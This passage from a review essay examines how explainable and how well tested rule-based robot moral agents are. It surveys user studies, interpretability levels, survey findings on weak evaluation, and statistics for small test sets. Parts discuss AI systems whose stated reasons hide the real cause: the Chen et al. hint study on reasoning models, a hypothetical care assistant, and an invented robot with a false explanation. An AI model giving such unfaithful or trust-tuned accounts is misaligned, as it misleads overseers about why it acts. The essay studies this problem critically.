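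Liao and colleagues also want the house to show the set it rejected beside the set it chose. They cite Tim Miller's finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A mother could then see that leaving the matter to her had been an option and what had outweighed it. The house could not explain why legality should outrank her family's autonomy, because its designers take the ranking as given and expect certification authorities to supply such rankings. Even with a fixed ranking, the result depends on how the sets are compared. Under the elitist principle, another method that Liao and colleagues consider, both sets are equally acceptable. They suggest that a further layer of argument may be needed to settle the order of the values.

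The explanation also depends on observations that the house may get wrong. Liao and colleagues assume that the house can turn sensor data into statements such as "a child is smoking marijuana", but a camera probably could not establish that the smoking was recreational. If the child was following a doctor's advice, the house would call the police and give an explanation in which every step after the first mistake was correct.

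Unlike many builders of logical agents, Liao and colleagues hold that explanations should be understandable to ordinary users. They say that a formal proof may be accessible to a regulator but is "not sufficient to constitute explainability to common people". They propose dialogues as a better form of explanation, but they did not test whether people understand them.

### The case for readable rules

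The best reason to expect good explanations from such agents is that the rule a person reads is also the rule the program uses. When the washroom robot's planner removes an action because of a norm, the log can record that norm for an engineer to read. A language model's stated reason has no such guaranteed link to its decision. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* adds that a language model may give different judgements, supported by different reasons, when someone poses the same dilemma twice. A rule-based program without random elements would produce the same decision and the same trace from the same facts.

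People can also audit rules before anything goes wrong. An auditor could list every place where people undress, compare the list with the robot's norms, and find that the norms cover washrooms but not changing rooms. Adding a norm for changing rooms would fix the omission. To audit a neural network, the auditor would have to test it on many pictures of changing rooms and hope that they resembled the images it would process in use.

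After a mistake, the trace helps an engineer find the cause. If the robot has photographed someone in a washroom, the engineer can check whether the norm was missing, whether the robot mistook the room for a kitchen, or whether the planner failed to apply the norm. These faults need different repairs, and the flattening problem makes them hard to tell apart in a single learned policy.

This is strong evidence that people can inspect the agent, and quite strong evidence that explanations citing a rule are faithful. It is weaker evidence that people can predict what the agent will do, because they also need to know how it applies the words in its rules. It doesn't directly support the claim that the agent's actions are justified, since a bad rule can be as readable as a good one.

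### What a readable trace leaves out

A symbol's name does not determine what the symbol responds to. Suppose a robot has the rule "do nothing that causes harm", and its program sets "harm" to true only when the robot expects to press on a person with more than a certain force. The robot will refuse to push someone that hard, and the trace will record that pushing causes harm. But the rule will not stop it from handing someone the wrong pills or reading a person's diary aloud to the neighbours, and the trace will record that neither causes harm. If the programmer renamed the symbol "X17", the robot would behave the same, but the trace would no longer look like evidence of moral understanding.

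Bickley and Torgler open their article by quoting the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who similarly says that a robot can't reliably follow an order to avoid harming people unless it understands what harm means in different situations. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) discusses a more general difficulty, which Badea and Artus had called the Interpretation Problem. Any symbol people give an agent has endless possible interpretations, so they can never be certain the agent will use it as they meant it. Engineers can still inspect and improve the code that sets "harm" to true when it uses a threshold of force, but this is much harder when a neural network sets the symbol.

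Many robots use learned networks to recognise people and places, so their readable traces start only with the network's output. If a robot reports that it took a photograph because it was in a kitchen, the log can show the label "kitchen" and every step that followed from it, but not why the network assigned that label to a room with tiles and a sink. For many moral mistakes, the labelling is the step that most needs explaining.

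Numbers inside the architecture can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a household robot leaves the vacuum off if it recalls that the grandmother needs a nap, but starts cleaning if it recalls that guests are coming. The fact about the nap has an activation of 1.12 and the fact about the guests has 1.08, so the robot recalls the nap and leaves the vacuum off. As in InfoRob's memory, these activations include random noise, which can reverse such a small difference, and without the noise this robot would have started cleaning.

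The robot could say that it stayed quiet because the grandmother needed her nap. This explanation is faithful in one sense, because the robot would have cleaned if it had not known about the nap. But it would also have cleaned if the noise had been slightly different. Someone who heard only about the nap would expect the robot to stay quiet the next day too, and might well be wrong. Coherence networks present a different problem. Many propositions adjust one another at once, so there may be no single link that explains the result.

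Even if every entry in a trace is clear, there may be too many to follow. An architecture that selects an action every 50 milliseconds selects 12,000 in a ten-minute conversation, and several rules may contribute to each one. Terran Mott and Tom Williams compare a cognitive architecture's moral reasoning to a Rube Goldberg machine, a comically elaborate device in which, for example, a rolling ball tips a bucket that switches on a lamp. Anyone can see how such a machine works by watching it, and they suggest using the comparison to design displays that make a robot's reasoning transparent. Such a display might help people follow a single decision, but it would not necessarily help them predict what the robot would do in a different situation.

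Summarizing a long trace makes it easier to follow, but the summary can mislead. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) warn that an explanation may become inaccurate if it is too simple, and that people without expertise would not notice. For example, "I don't take photographs in washrooms" is easy to remember but false if the robot photographs empty washrooms for the cleaning staff. The person or program writing the summary has to select the exceptions that matter to the listener.

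### How much interpretability does an agent need?

Since every kind of explanation has its costs, Vijayaraghavan and Badea ask how much a particular agent needs. They use "interpretability" for anything that helps people understand or trust an agent, and they treat it mainly as a tool for finding and correcting mistakes. They distinguish four levels, ordered loosely by how hard it is to build an agent that reaches them:

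1. A black box offers no view of its reasoning.
2. A black box with post-hoc explanations has a second model that explains its decisions afterwards.
3. An agent with algorithmic transparency has a learning process that people understand formally, so they may be able to prove limits on what it does.
4. A decomposable agent gives an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

The minimum level depends on what the agent does, how powerful it is and who uses it. Vijayaraghavan and Badea give the example of a program that someone writes to pick out cheerful news stories for their own use. It hardly affects anyone else, so it could be safe without any transparency. If millions of people used it, it might help create echo chambers and polarise a society, so its developers would have to meet a higher standard. The table summarises their recommendations.

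| Kind of agent | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box with a narrow, well-defined task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups in the population |
| Agent with a single purpose | Guarantees about how the algorithm behaves |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus step-by-step explanations for the task in hand |
| Very large agent, or many agents working together | Strong guarantees about behaviour |
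| Agent with several groups of stakeholders | Explanations suited to each group, in technical form and in plain words |

They also recommend that developers keep an agent's moral objectives separate from its performance objectives and start from explicit principles, with or without learning, instead of letting the agent learn its morality entirely from its environment. GRACE, which places a moral module in front of an opaque agent, follows both recommendations.

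The proposal usefully ties the demand for explanations to the damage an agent could do, rather than requiring every moral agent to be fully transparent. But the minimum levels are judgements, not measured thresholds. Vijayaraghavan and Badea say that they are "proposing general safety rules based on limited evidence" and expect the levels to change with more evidence. They also acknowledge that the types of interpretability do not rank neatly by how complex their explanations are. For instance, a mathematical account of how a robot learns ranks above a post-hoc explanation, but someone the robot has just refused would probably find a faithful post-hoc explanation more helpful.

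Agents that combine rules with learning are also hard to place on such a scale, because their parts belong to different levels. Dargasz's bridge agent, for example, had a readable reason theory but still pushed people into the water when one of its neural networks failed. If a minimum level is meant to protect people, it probably has to apply to every part that can change what the agent does, including those its readable rules depend on.

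## Have the explanations been tested, and what did the tests find?

Someone who had read the rules of Dargasz's bridge agent would not have expected it to keep pushing people off the right-hand bridge. Researchers can measure how well an explanation helps people predict what an agent will do. They give people the explanation, describe a new situation and ask what the agent will decide.

### Predicting a robot's next verdict

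Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, ran an experiment of this kind. Their program does not use a cognitive architecture, but like the washroom robot it has a planner. It checks each plan against one of three principles:

- Deontology permits a plan if no action in it is bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable outcome is better than the one it leads to.
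- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if it causes none of the bad facts that hold at the end.

In the trolley case, a man can pull a lever to steer the trolley away from five people and towards one. Krarup and colleagues valued the five people's deaths at −5 and their survival at 5, and the one person's death at −1 and survival at 1. Pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores −5 + 1 = −4, so utilitarianism permits only pulling. Deontology permits both, because neither is bad in itself. Do-no-harm permits only doing nothing, because pulling the lever would cause the one person's death, whereas the trolley was already heading for the five.

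The program explains its verdicts in two ways. A non-contrastive explanation gives one verdict and the reason for it. A contrastive explanation answers a question such as "Why did you leave the lever alone rather than pull it?" To answer, the program makes a second plan that includes the alternative, checks it against the principle, and reports both verdicts with their reasons.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online for the experiment. They kept data from 245, excluding anyone who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30. Each participant read the lever case and then a robot's judgement of it, with an explanation that used one of the three principles in one of the two forms. This made six groups of about 40 people.

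Next, the participants read a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They rated how likely the robot was to give each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, or neither is. Their instructions were to apply what they knew about the robot and set their own views aside.

The principle in the explanation clearly affected these predictions (F(6, 944) = 33.45, p < 0.0001). Partial eta squared, calculated from these figures, is about 0.18, so the principle accounted for roughly 18 per cent of the variation in the ratings not explained by the other factors in the analysis. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than people who had read either of the other explanations.

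Krarup and colleagues also expected contrastive explanations to work better. Those explanations tended to have a stronger influence, but no difference between the two forms was statistically significant. The closest to significance was among people who had read the do-no-harm explanation, where the contrastive group was more confident that the robot would permit refraining (p = 0.065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may work out the missing contrast for themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information.

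The other result that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07) was that people were more inclined to expect the robot to reject both options on the bridge after a contrastive deontological explanation. This is odd because they had just been told that doing nothing is not inherently bad, so the robot should permit refraining. If the difference is real, the longer explanation made people's predictions worse.

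Krarup and colleagues conclude that the explanations let people form a mental model of the robot's moral reasoning. They are right that participants can't simply have reported their own moral views, since groups formed at random should have held similar views on average. But participants in the utilitarian and do-no-harm groups could have predicted the robot's verdict without understanding its principle, by assuming that its verdict on sacrificing one person on the tracks would probably apply on the bridge too.

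The deontological groups provide better evidence, because their robot permitted pulling the lever but should forbid the push. However, the explanation didn't include the judgement that pushing a man off a bridge is inherently bad, so participants had to supply it themselves. They could do so because nearly everyone agrees on it. They would have had more trouble with an action such as lying to a frightened patient, because people disagree about whether that is bad in itself.

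The bridge case also cannot show whether people distinguished the deontological robot from the do-no-harm robot, because both forbid pushing and permit refraining. A better test would be a case where a worker can open a valve to divert poisonous gas from a room with five people to a room with one. If opening a valve is not bad in itself, the deontological robot permits it and the do-no-harm robot forbids it.

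The experiment shows that different explanations lead to different predictions, which is more than most work on moral agents can show. But every group received an explanation, so the experiment didn't measure what people would have predicted without one. If most people already assume that a robot will refuse to push anyone off a bridge, the do-no-harm explanation may have taught its readers nothing. To find out how much an explanation improves predictions, researchers would need a group that saw only the robot's verdict.

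### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a robot is easier than testing their predictions. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, did this with an imaginary shopping robot. Its user wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. It has two rules:

1. Never leave the shop holding something you have not bought.
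2. Leave the shop holding as many things as possible.

The robot counts how many items break each rule. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so no number of extra items can make up for a theft. If the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch, it breaks only the lower-priority rule, for one item. If it buys the watch and steals the glasses, it breaks only the rule against stealing, for one item. The robot therefore buys one item and leaves the other.

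To answer a "why" question, the program looks for a course of action in which the robot would have done otherwise, and compares the rules broken there with those broken by what the robot actually did. Asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot says it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user asks for details, it describes the theft it would have had to commit. Asked why it bought the glasses, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, because buying the watch would have been just as good. This is useful because a program without this feature might have invented a reason for an arbitrary choice.

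Eighty-nine people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read five short dialogues in one of three versions. The first version contained the program's full answers in ordinary English. In the second, the robot gave vague answers, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules", without identifying the alternative or the rules. The third had the same content as the first but expressed the rules almost as logical formulas. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale.

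| What the statement was about | Effect of the version (partial eta squared) | Full version rated significantly higher than |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the robot is trying to communicate | 0.25 | Both other versions |
| Understanding how the robot makes decisions | 0.28 | Both other versions |
| Trusting the robot to obey norms in a principled way | 0.12 | Only the version with formulas |

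The choice of version affected reported understanding more than twice as much as it affected trust. The difference in trust between the full and the vague version fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the robot. Someone who understood the order of the rules could predict that the robot would come home with nothing if it had no money, while someone who mainly remembered that it must leave with everything might expect it to steal. Both could strongly agree that they understood how the robot makes decisions, and Kasenberg and colleagues asked no question that would have shown which of them had understood the rules.

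The comparison versions were also rather weak, since one left out information people needed and the other was hard to read. The results support naming the relevant rules in plain English, but they don't show that the program's explanations are better than a competent human writer's.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) examines what a robot's questions can unintentionally imply. Suppose someone tells a hospital robot to unplug "the ventilator" while two patients are on ventilators. If the robot asks "Which one?", it seems willing to unplug either. The paper cites earlier experiments in which such questions misrepresented a robot's moral intentions and weakened people's own norms. In its own experiment, a request that took the morality of the command into account avoided giving people the wrong impression of what the robot was willing to do. It also reinforced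 their norms, or at least did not weaken them as the earlier requests had.

### What people trust, and what they want to hear

A robot that faces two conflicting norms has to break one, and some people around it will disapprove. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* presents three experiments, with a total of 3,596 participants, on what the robot should say afterwards. It distinguishes a mere explanation, which tells people why the robot acted, from a justification, which also tells them which norms or values the action upheld.

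Justifications did more than mere explanations to reduce disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for breaking a particular norm and still see it as generally competent to make trustworthy decisions.

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that Malle and Phillips reached a similar result in 2023. In their moral dilemmas, justifications that appealed to norms preserved trust and reduced blame, unlike causal explanations that were correct but mentioned no norms. This result is useful to designers who want people to accept their robots, but it also means that people's trust in a robot is poor evidence that its explanations are faithful. The washroom robot that couldn't take the photograph because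 its camera was damp would probably gain more trust by citing privacy than by giving the real reason.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues found another case in which the most reassuring explanation might not be the true one. A human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and knowingly taken the fastest route. Citing an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness the researchers measured, while citing a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its perceived goodwill (benevolence) or integrity. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners.

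Moral agents make this kind of choice, since they give up one thing for another. A company that tuned its robot's explanations to maximise trust might therefore end up with one that describes its choices as mistakes. The two sets of findings may still be compatible. Getting there faster is a reason for taking a risk, but people are unlikely to respect it as a moral value when they are the ones exposed to the danger.

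People also judge a robot's justification partly by whether a robot could have that reason. Vonasch and co-authors studied how people respond when a person or robot offers them a cookie and two dollars, and justifies the offer by saying that they had eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, so they suspected hidden bad intentions or risks, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. The robot was being too generous and broke no moral norm, so the finding may not apply to refusals.

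Hanson and colleagues asked which reasons people want to hear when a robot has more than one reason to refuse a request. In their videos, someone tells a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. The robot refuses and either gives no reason, says the action would be wrong, says it would probably fail, or gives both reasons. Each of 97 participants watched three of the nine possible requests, saw all four refusals each time, and picked the one they preferred.

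| Reason given for refusing | Times chosen (out of 291) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The action would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 | 4% |

Nearly nine in ten choices therefore included the moral reason. These preferences did not depend on how wrong the action was or how difficult it was for the robot. Some participants objected to any mention of the robot's ability because they thought it weakened the moral point. Others wanted the full account so they could supervise the robot better or so nobody would repeat the request.

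The researchers had told participants beforehand that throwing was nearly impossible for the robot. People who hadn't been told might have wanted this information more. Participants also considered every request wrong, with an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7 even when the cup was empty. The study therefore can't settle how a robot should refuse a request that is only slightly rude.

Hanson and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred, but a preferred explanation can be misleading. If a robot says only that throwing coffee would be wrong, it implies that it is able to throw it. If the robot would have refused anyway because its arms are too weak, the moral reason is at best half of the explanation.

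### Changing the cause that the explanation names

To find out whether an explanation is faithful, engineers have to intervene on the agent itself, as in the test that exposed the damp camera. Questionnaires about trust or understanding can't show this, because the people who answer them see only what the robot tells them.

The household robot in the earlier example has a noisy memory, so it may recall the grandmother's nap and stay quiet, or recall the expected guests and start cleaning. In a hypothetical test, its engineers have saved its complete state from 100 afternoons on which it stayed quiet and gave the nap as its reason. They restart it from each saved state with fresh noise. A second robot gives the same explanation, but it actually keeps its vacuum off because of a rule about low batteries, and its speech software merely adds a sentence about the nap. The counts below are invented.

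| Change before the restart | First robot starts cleaning | Second robot starts cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Delete the fact about the nap | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Charge the battery | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Deleting the nap makes the first robot clean on 60 more afternoons than restarting it unchanged does, so the nap in its explanation is a real cause. Without the unchanged restarts, the engineers would have attributed all 100 afternoons to the nap. The other 40 were due to chance, which the robot's explanation leaves out. For the second robot, deleting the nap changes nothing, so its explanation is false.

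Vijayaraghavan and Badea list measures that other researchers have used for explanations of opaque models, including fidelity (how closely the explanation matches what the model does) and consistency (whether the model gets the same explanation each time). The second robot would score perfectly on consistency because it mentions the nap every afternoon, and only a fidelity test would show that its explanation doesn't match what it does.

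The simplest form of the test can also reject a good explanation. Suppose a robot refuses to throw hot coffee at someone because a norm forbids it and its arms are too weak, and either reason would be enough. If the engineers only delete the norm or only strengthen the arms, the robot still refuses because of the other reason. Each change on its own makes the named cause seem to have no effect, so the engineers also have to make both changes together.

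The program built by Krarup and colleagues accounts for this in its explanations. Deontology forbids a plan that contains two bad actions, and either action is sufficient to make the plan impermissible. But removing only one would not make the plan permissible, so the program can give both as the necessary reason. The user then knows everything that has to change to make the plan acceptable.

Agents built on cognitive architectures should be unusually easy to test by changing the cause an agent names for its decision and checking whether the decision changes. Engineers can delete a fact from memory or switch off a norm and then run the agent again, whereas a neural network may not store either in a single place. Yet in the evaluations that Hajdas describes, builders checked whether an agent chose the intended action or, in InfoRob's case, what people thought of it. None of them ran this test.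 Someone may have run it on an agent outside his review, but builders apparently did not run it before publishing the systems they most often present as explainable.

Running Cogent with a duty-based agent and a utilitarian one comes somewhat closer to testing the explanations, because the designers changed the moral reasoning and watched the result. But this tests a whole theory at once, so it can't show whether the agent's account of a particular decision identifies the right consideration.

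Dargasz's two-bridge experiment comes even closer, although she used it to study what the agent had learned, not to test explanations. The trained agent avoided the left bridge when a person was on it, but it still crossed by the right bridge after Dargasz moved the person there. An observer might naturally have said that the agent avoided the left bridge because of the person, and that explanation would have been wrong even though it fitted the agent's written rule.

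### How often written reasoning reveals the cause

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

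On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. So in most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer. The same could happen with a moral decision. For example, an AI care assistant might approve a risky request because the user mentions that a doctor agrees, but cite only respect for the user's autonomy in its reasoning.

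Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The questions mostly tested knowledge and reasoning rather than moral judgement. Hints are also only one kind of influence, and the researchers knew to look for them because they had planted them. An ordinary moral decision has no planted cause, so researchers would not know in advance what to look for.

Agents with explicit rules may well do much better than this when they report the rule directly from the log. But many also have a speech component that rewords the log, or a neural network that recognises places. Builders of these agents would have to count how often the stated cause made a difference, as Chen and colleagues did for language models.

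## How much can an experiment with a few scenarios show?

The washroom robot, CareBot, the Soar home robot and the ARCADIA agent were each tested in only a few situations, all chosen by their builders. To find out how typical this is, Hajdas looked for working systems that use a cognitive architecture for moral reasoning. He searched five databases for papers that combined "cognitive architecture", "ACT-R", "Soar" or "LIDA" with a word beginning with "moral" or "ethic", and considered eight more papers he had found elsewhere. Many results were humanities papers that matched only because they contained the word "soar". After he screened titles, abstracts and full texts, nine studies remained.

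Six of the studies built artificial moral agents and three modelled human moral judgement. No two used the same architecture, and they shared no benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Hajdas found that the four agents named above had no formal validation, and at most a statement of which actions would count as success. Of the six studies that built agents, only InfoRob's had a dedicated validation, which was its questionnaire.

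He wrote this bachelor's thesis alone in ten weeks, without checking the papers' claims, and he warns that another researcher might have read some of the papers differently. He also excluded systems that use neural networks, which rules out most of the newer agents that combine learning with a moral module, although one of the nine is called MONE, short for "MOral Neural Engine". He searched for only three architectures by name, so he could have missed, for example, a paper on DIARC that never used the phrase "cognitive architecture".

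No architecture appears twice in these nine papers, but that may not be true of the whole field. The finding that testing is weak is better supported, because larger teams reached similar conclusions about machine ethics in general.

### What larger surveys found

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covered 49 papers describing 48 systems. Several people classified each system, and the team then sent the results to 45 of the systems' authors for checking. Eighteen replied, and the team changed six entries in response. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example or a remark that the results looked reasonable. About half of the rest used tests, and the others used formal proofs.

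*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work on agents that learn from rewards, which Hajdas had mostly left out. It selected 62 papers from 605 search results, although another passage gives the number of papers as 48. Very few teams used the same test settings. Two papers used a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is unethical, and four papers by a single team used a game about putting rubbish in a bin. Researchers generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethics, instead of with agents built on a rival ethical approach.

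Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, also found, without giving a count, that many publications lack an evaluation, especially those that start from written principles. They suggest that many of these systems are too incomplete to run. When researchers do run tests, they often invent both the scenarios and the criteria for success.

| Survey | Systems covered | Finding about evaluation |
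|---|---|---|
| Hajdas | 9 studies using cognitive architectures | No shared benchmark; one dedicated validation among six agent-building studies |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 48 machines of all kinds | Over half with no evaluation or an informal one |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | 62 (or 48) papers on reinforcement learning | Few shared settings; comparisons mostly with agents that have no ethics |
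| Zhong and colleagues | A representative selection | No standard metric; many papers with no evaluation |

These counts depend on what a reviewer accepts as an evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues list CareBot as a system tested against laws, but Hajdas found no evaluation of it beyond the fact that a simulation exists. Hajdas is probably right, because CareBot's designers proposed tests based on legal cases but reported no results from them.

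Shared benchmarks exist for language models. According to *EEFA* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI agents, established ones such as ETHICS and MoralBench require a model to label a scenario, not to act in it. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers on the ethics of language models, which found that the vast majority used prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A model can do well on these without being able to notice such features on its own. *ABHBench* (2026) instead evaluates models from the point of view of an agent that has to act. A robot that only understands requests for photographs could not take any of these tests, so builders who use cognitive architectures would need their own benchmark.

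### Ten successes in a row

Suppose a robot makes the right decision in ten independent test runs. If it failed half the time, it would pass all ten only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so its builders can safely rule out a failure rate that high. But if it failed a quarter of the time, it would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

To turn this into a limit, statisticians ask which failure rate p would leave only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failure in n runs:

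(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would make a perfect result less than 5 per cent likely.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of runs, the bound is close to 3 divided by n, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many runs. Whether a bound is good enough depends on how often the robot has to decide. A robot that handles twenty requests a day and fails at 3 per cent of them makes about four mistakes a week.

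The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but for many of these agents they are not. A program with no random elements makes the same decision every time it receives exactly the same input, so a thousand runs on that input provide no more information about its decisions than one run.

On a physical robot, the camera image changes a little from run to run, so repeating a test gives some new information. But suppose a team tests its robot twenty times in each of five buildings, and the robot's mistakes depend almost entirely on whether a building's washrooms look like its kitchens. The team has 100 runs but only about five independent observations. If no run failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 45 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

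Even many independent runs support a bound only for the kind of situation the team sampled. More runs with a person on the left bridge would never have shown that Dargasz's agent would push someone off the right bridge.

### Situations nobody tried

A moral decision about a photograph might depend on features such as whether anyone present is asleep, undressed, ill, a child or a visitor, whether they have agreed to the picture, and whether the door is closed. Ten such yes-or-no features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Five scenarios cover less than half a per cent of these combinations, and each further feature doubles the number of combinations.

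Builders can object that they don't need to try every combination, because most moral rules depend on only a few features. This is a good objection, and software engineers have a method based on it. Instead of trying all combinations, they choose tests so that every pair of features appears in all four ways (yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, no and no). For three features, four situations are enough:

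| Situation | Someone is undressed | Someone is injured | They have agreed to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

A small set of systematically chosen scenarios can be quite informative. For ten features, six such scenarios can cover every pair, and twelve can cover every group of three.

The method misses mistakes that appear only when more features combine than the tests cover. In the example above, no situation includes a person who is undressed, injured and has not agreed to the picture, so a robot that goes wrong only in that case would pass. The method also tests only the features that someone has listed. If nobody listed mirrors, none of the tests will show whether the robot photographs a person reflected from the next room.

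Yes-or-no features are also too coarse for testing agents that add up weights. A small change in one number can switch Cogent's choice from one action to another, so its tests would have to include values just above and just below the point where the choice switches.

### When the same person writes the rule and the test

For the washroom robot, the Soar robot and the ARCADIA agent, the people who wrote the rule also decided what counted as passing the test.

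An agent can fail such tests, for example because of a programming error or a faulty sensor, so they are worth running. Engineers call this verification, which means showing that a system meets its written specification. But the tests can't reveal a mistake in the specification itself, because the same person decided what the agent should do and what would count as success.

Suppose a building has ten kinds of private place and the designer thinks of eight. She writes a norm and a test for each of the eight, and the robot passes every test. Someone else then tests it in all ten, and it fails in the changing room and the first-aid room. The designer's score of 100 per cent was inflated because she had left the same two places out of both the norms and the tests. Writing more tests herself would not have helped unless she had also thought of more places.

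This problem seems to be common. For most of the algorithms they reviewed, Vishwanath and colleagues found no statement of who had decided what was right or wrong. They warn of "anecdotal ethics" and want researchers to build closer ties with moral philosophy and moral psychology.

Researchers have tried to use well-known moral dilemmas as an outside standard. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) calls these dilemmas "whetstones" and describes objective validation as an unresolved problem. Using a dilemma that somebody else invented removes some of the circularity. However, people disagree about the answer to most famous dilemmas, so a builder can still treat whichever answer the agent gives as correct.

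The law is another possible standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover most everyday moral questions. Lying is usually legal, for example, but people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them.

Winfield's experiments show that a test can be informative without a perfect standard. Observers could easily see whether a stand-in human fell into the hole, without relying on the robot's internal danger scores. The trials with two stand-ins exposed the robot's indecision, which further successes with one stand-in could not have revealed.

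### Would a simpler program have passed?

A robot that refuses to take photographs in washrooms could be running a large cognitive architecture or a single line of code:

if the room is a washroom, refuse to photograph people

Both would pass the test in the washroom. A program that never picks up yellow objects would also pass the test with the two keys, though we wouldn't say it has self-control. As Slavkovik argues, behaviour alone doesn't show how an agent makes its moral decisions, so a successful run is weak evidence that the architecture caused the success.

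Hajdas found that the researchers in the nine studies had a moral behaviour in mind and chose an architecture they expected to support it. None of the studies mainly aimed to evaluate an architecture's capacity for moral reasoning. He judged that many of the resulting systems do no better than existing solutions that use no cognitive architecture.

An ablation that switches off an agent's moral component can show what that component contributes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) compares agents with and without such a component on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which the player chooses how the story continues. The comparison covers learning agents and language-model agents. For the language-model agents, the moral component was an ethical prompt. The agent behaved more morally with the prompt than without it on every measure except deception, where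 it was slightly worse.

This comparison improves on most tests of moral agents because other researchers wrote the games, and the version without a moral component shows how the agent would have behaved otherwise. The paper's conclusion that the agents' decisions are "consistently aligned with moral value" is too strong, since one measure got worse. The paper also acknowledges that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option, although it counts against the agent in the benchmark.

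Switching off an agent's moral part does not show whether its architecture contributes anything. If a Soar agent behaves well with its moral rules and badly without them, the rules clearly matter, but they might work just as well in a short program without Soar. To show that Soar contributes something, the agent's builders would have to give the same rules and input to a simpler program and find situations that only the Soar agent handles correctly.

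### Small groups, and what people's ratings measure

If InfoRob's 63 participants were split evenly between the two versions of the robot, each group would have about 32 people. The statistical power of such a study is the probability of getting a significant result if a difference of a certain size exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent.

With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a study can detect with that probability is approximately

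d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here d is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers spread around the average. The number 2.8 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and the 80 per cent target. With 32 people per group, d is 0.7, so if ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the study can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 points or more. Detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 63 people per group, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 390.

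A small study can easily miss a real effect, and it tends to exaggerate the effects it does find. Suppose the true difference between two robots is 0.3 standard deviations. With 32 people per group, a measured difference is statistically significant only if it is about 0.5 or more. The study has less than a one in four chance of measuring a difference that large, and if it does, the measured difference will be at least one and a half times the real one.

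The other problem with the questionnaire is that it measured only how ethical InfoRob seemed, which a larger sample would not change. People who talk to a robot for a few minutes can observe its manner and words, but not what it would have said to someone else or whether the alternative it offered was safe.

Researchers could test how much a robot's manner affects its ratings for ethics by varying its manner and its decision separately. One group would watch the robot politely refuse to hand over the wrong pills, and another would watch it refuse bluntly. Two more groups would watch it hand them over, one group seeing it do so politely and the other bluntly. If the polite robot gets much higher ratings whichever decision it makes, the ratings mostly measure politeness. If the ratings depend mainly on the decision, they are more useful, although they still reflect what the participants believe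 is right.

Perceived ethicality is worth measuring to find out whether people will accept a robot in their homes. It is misleading only when builders present it as evidence that the robot makes good decisions.

### What a demonstration can establish

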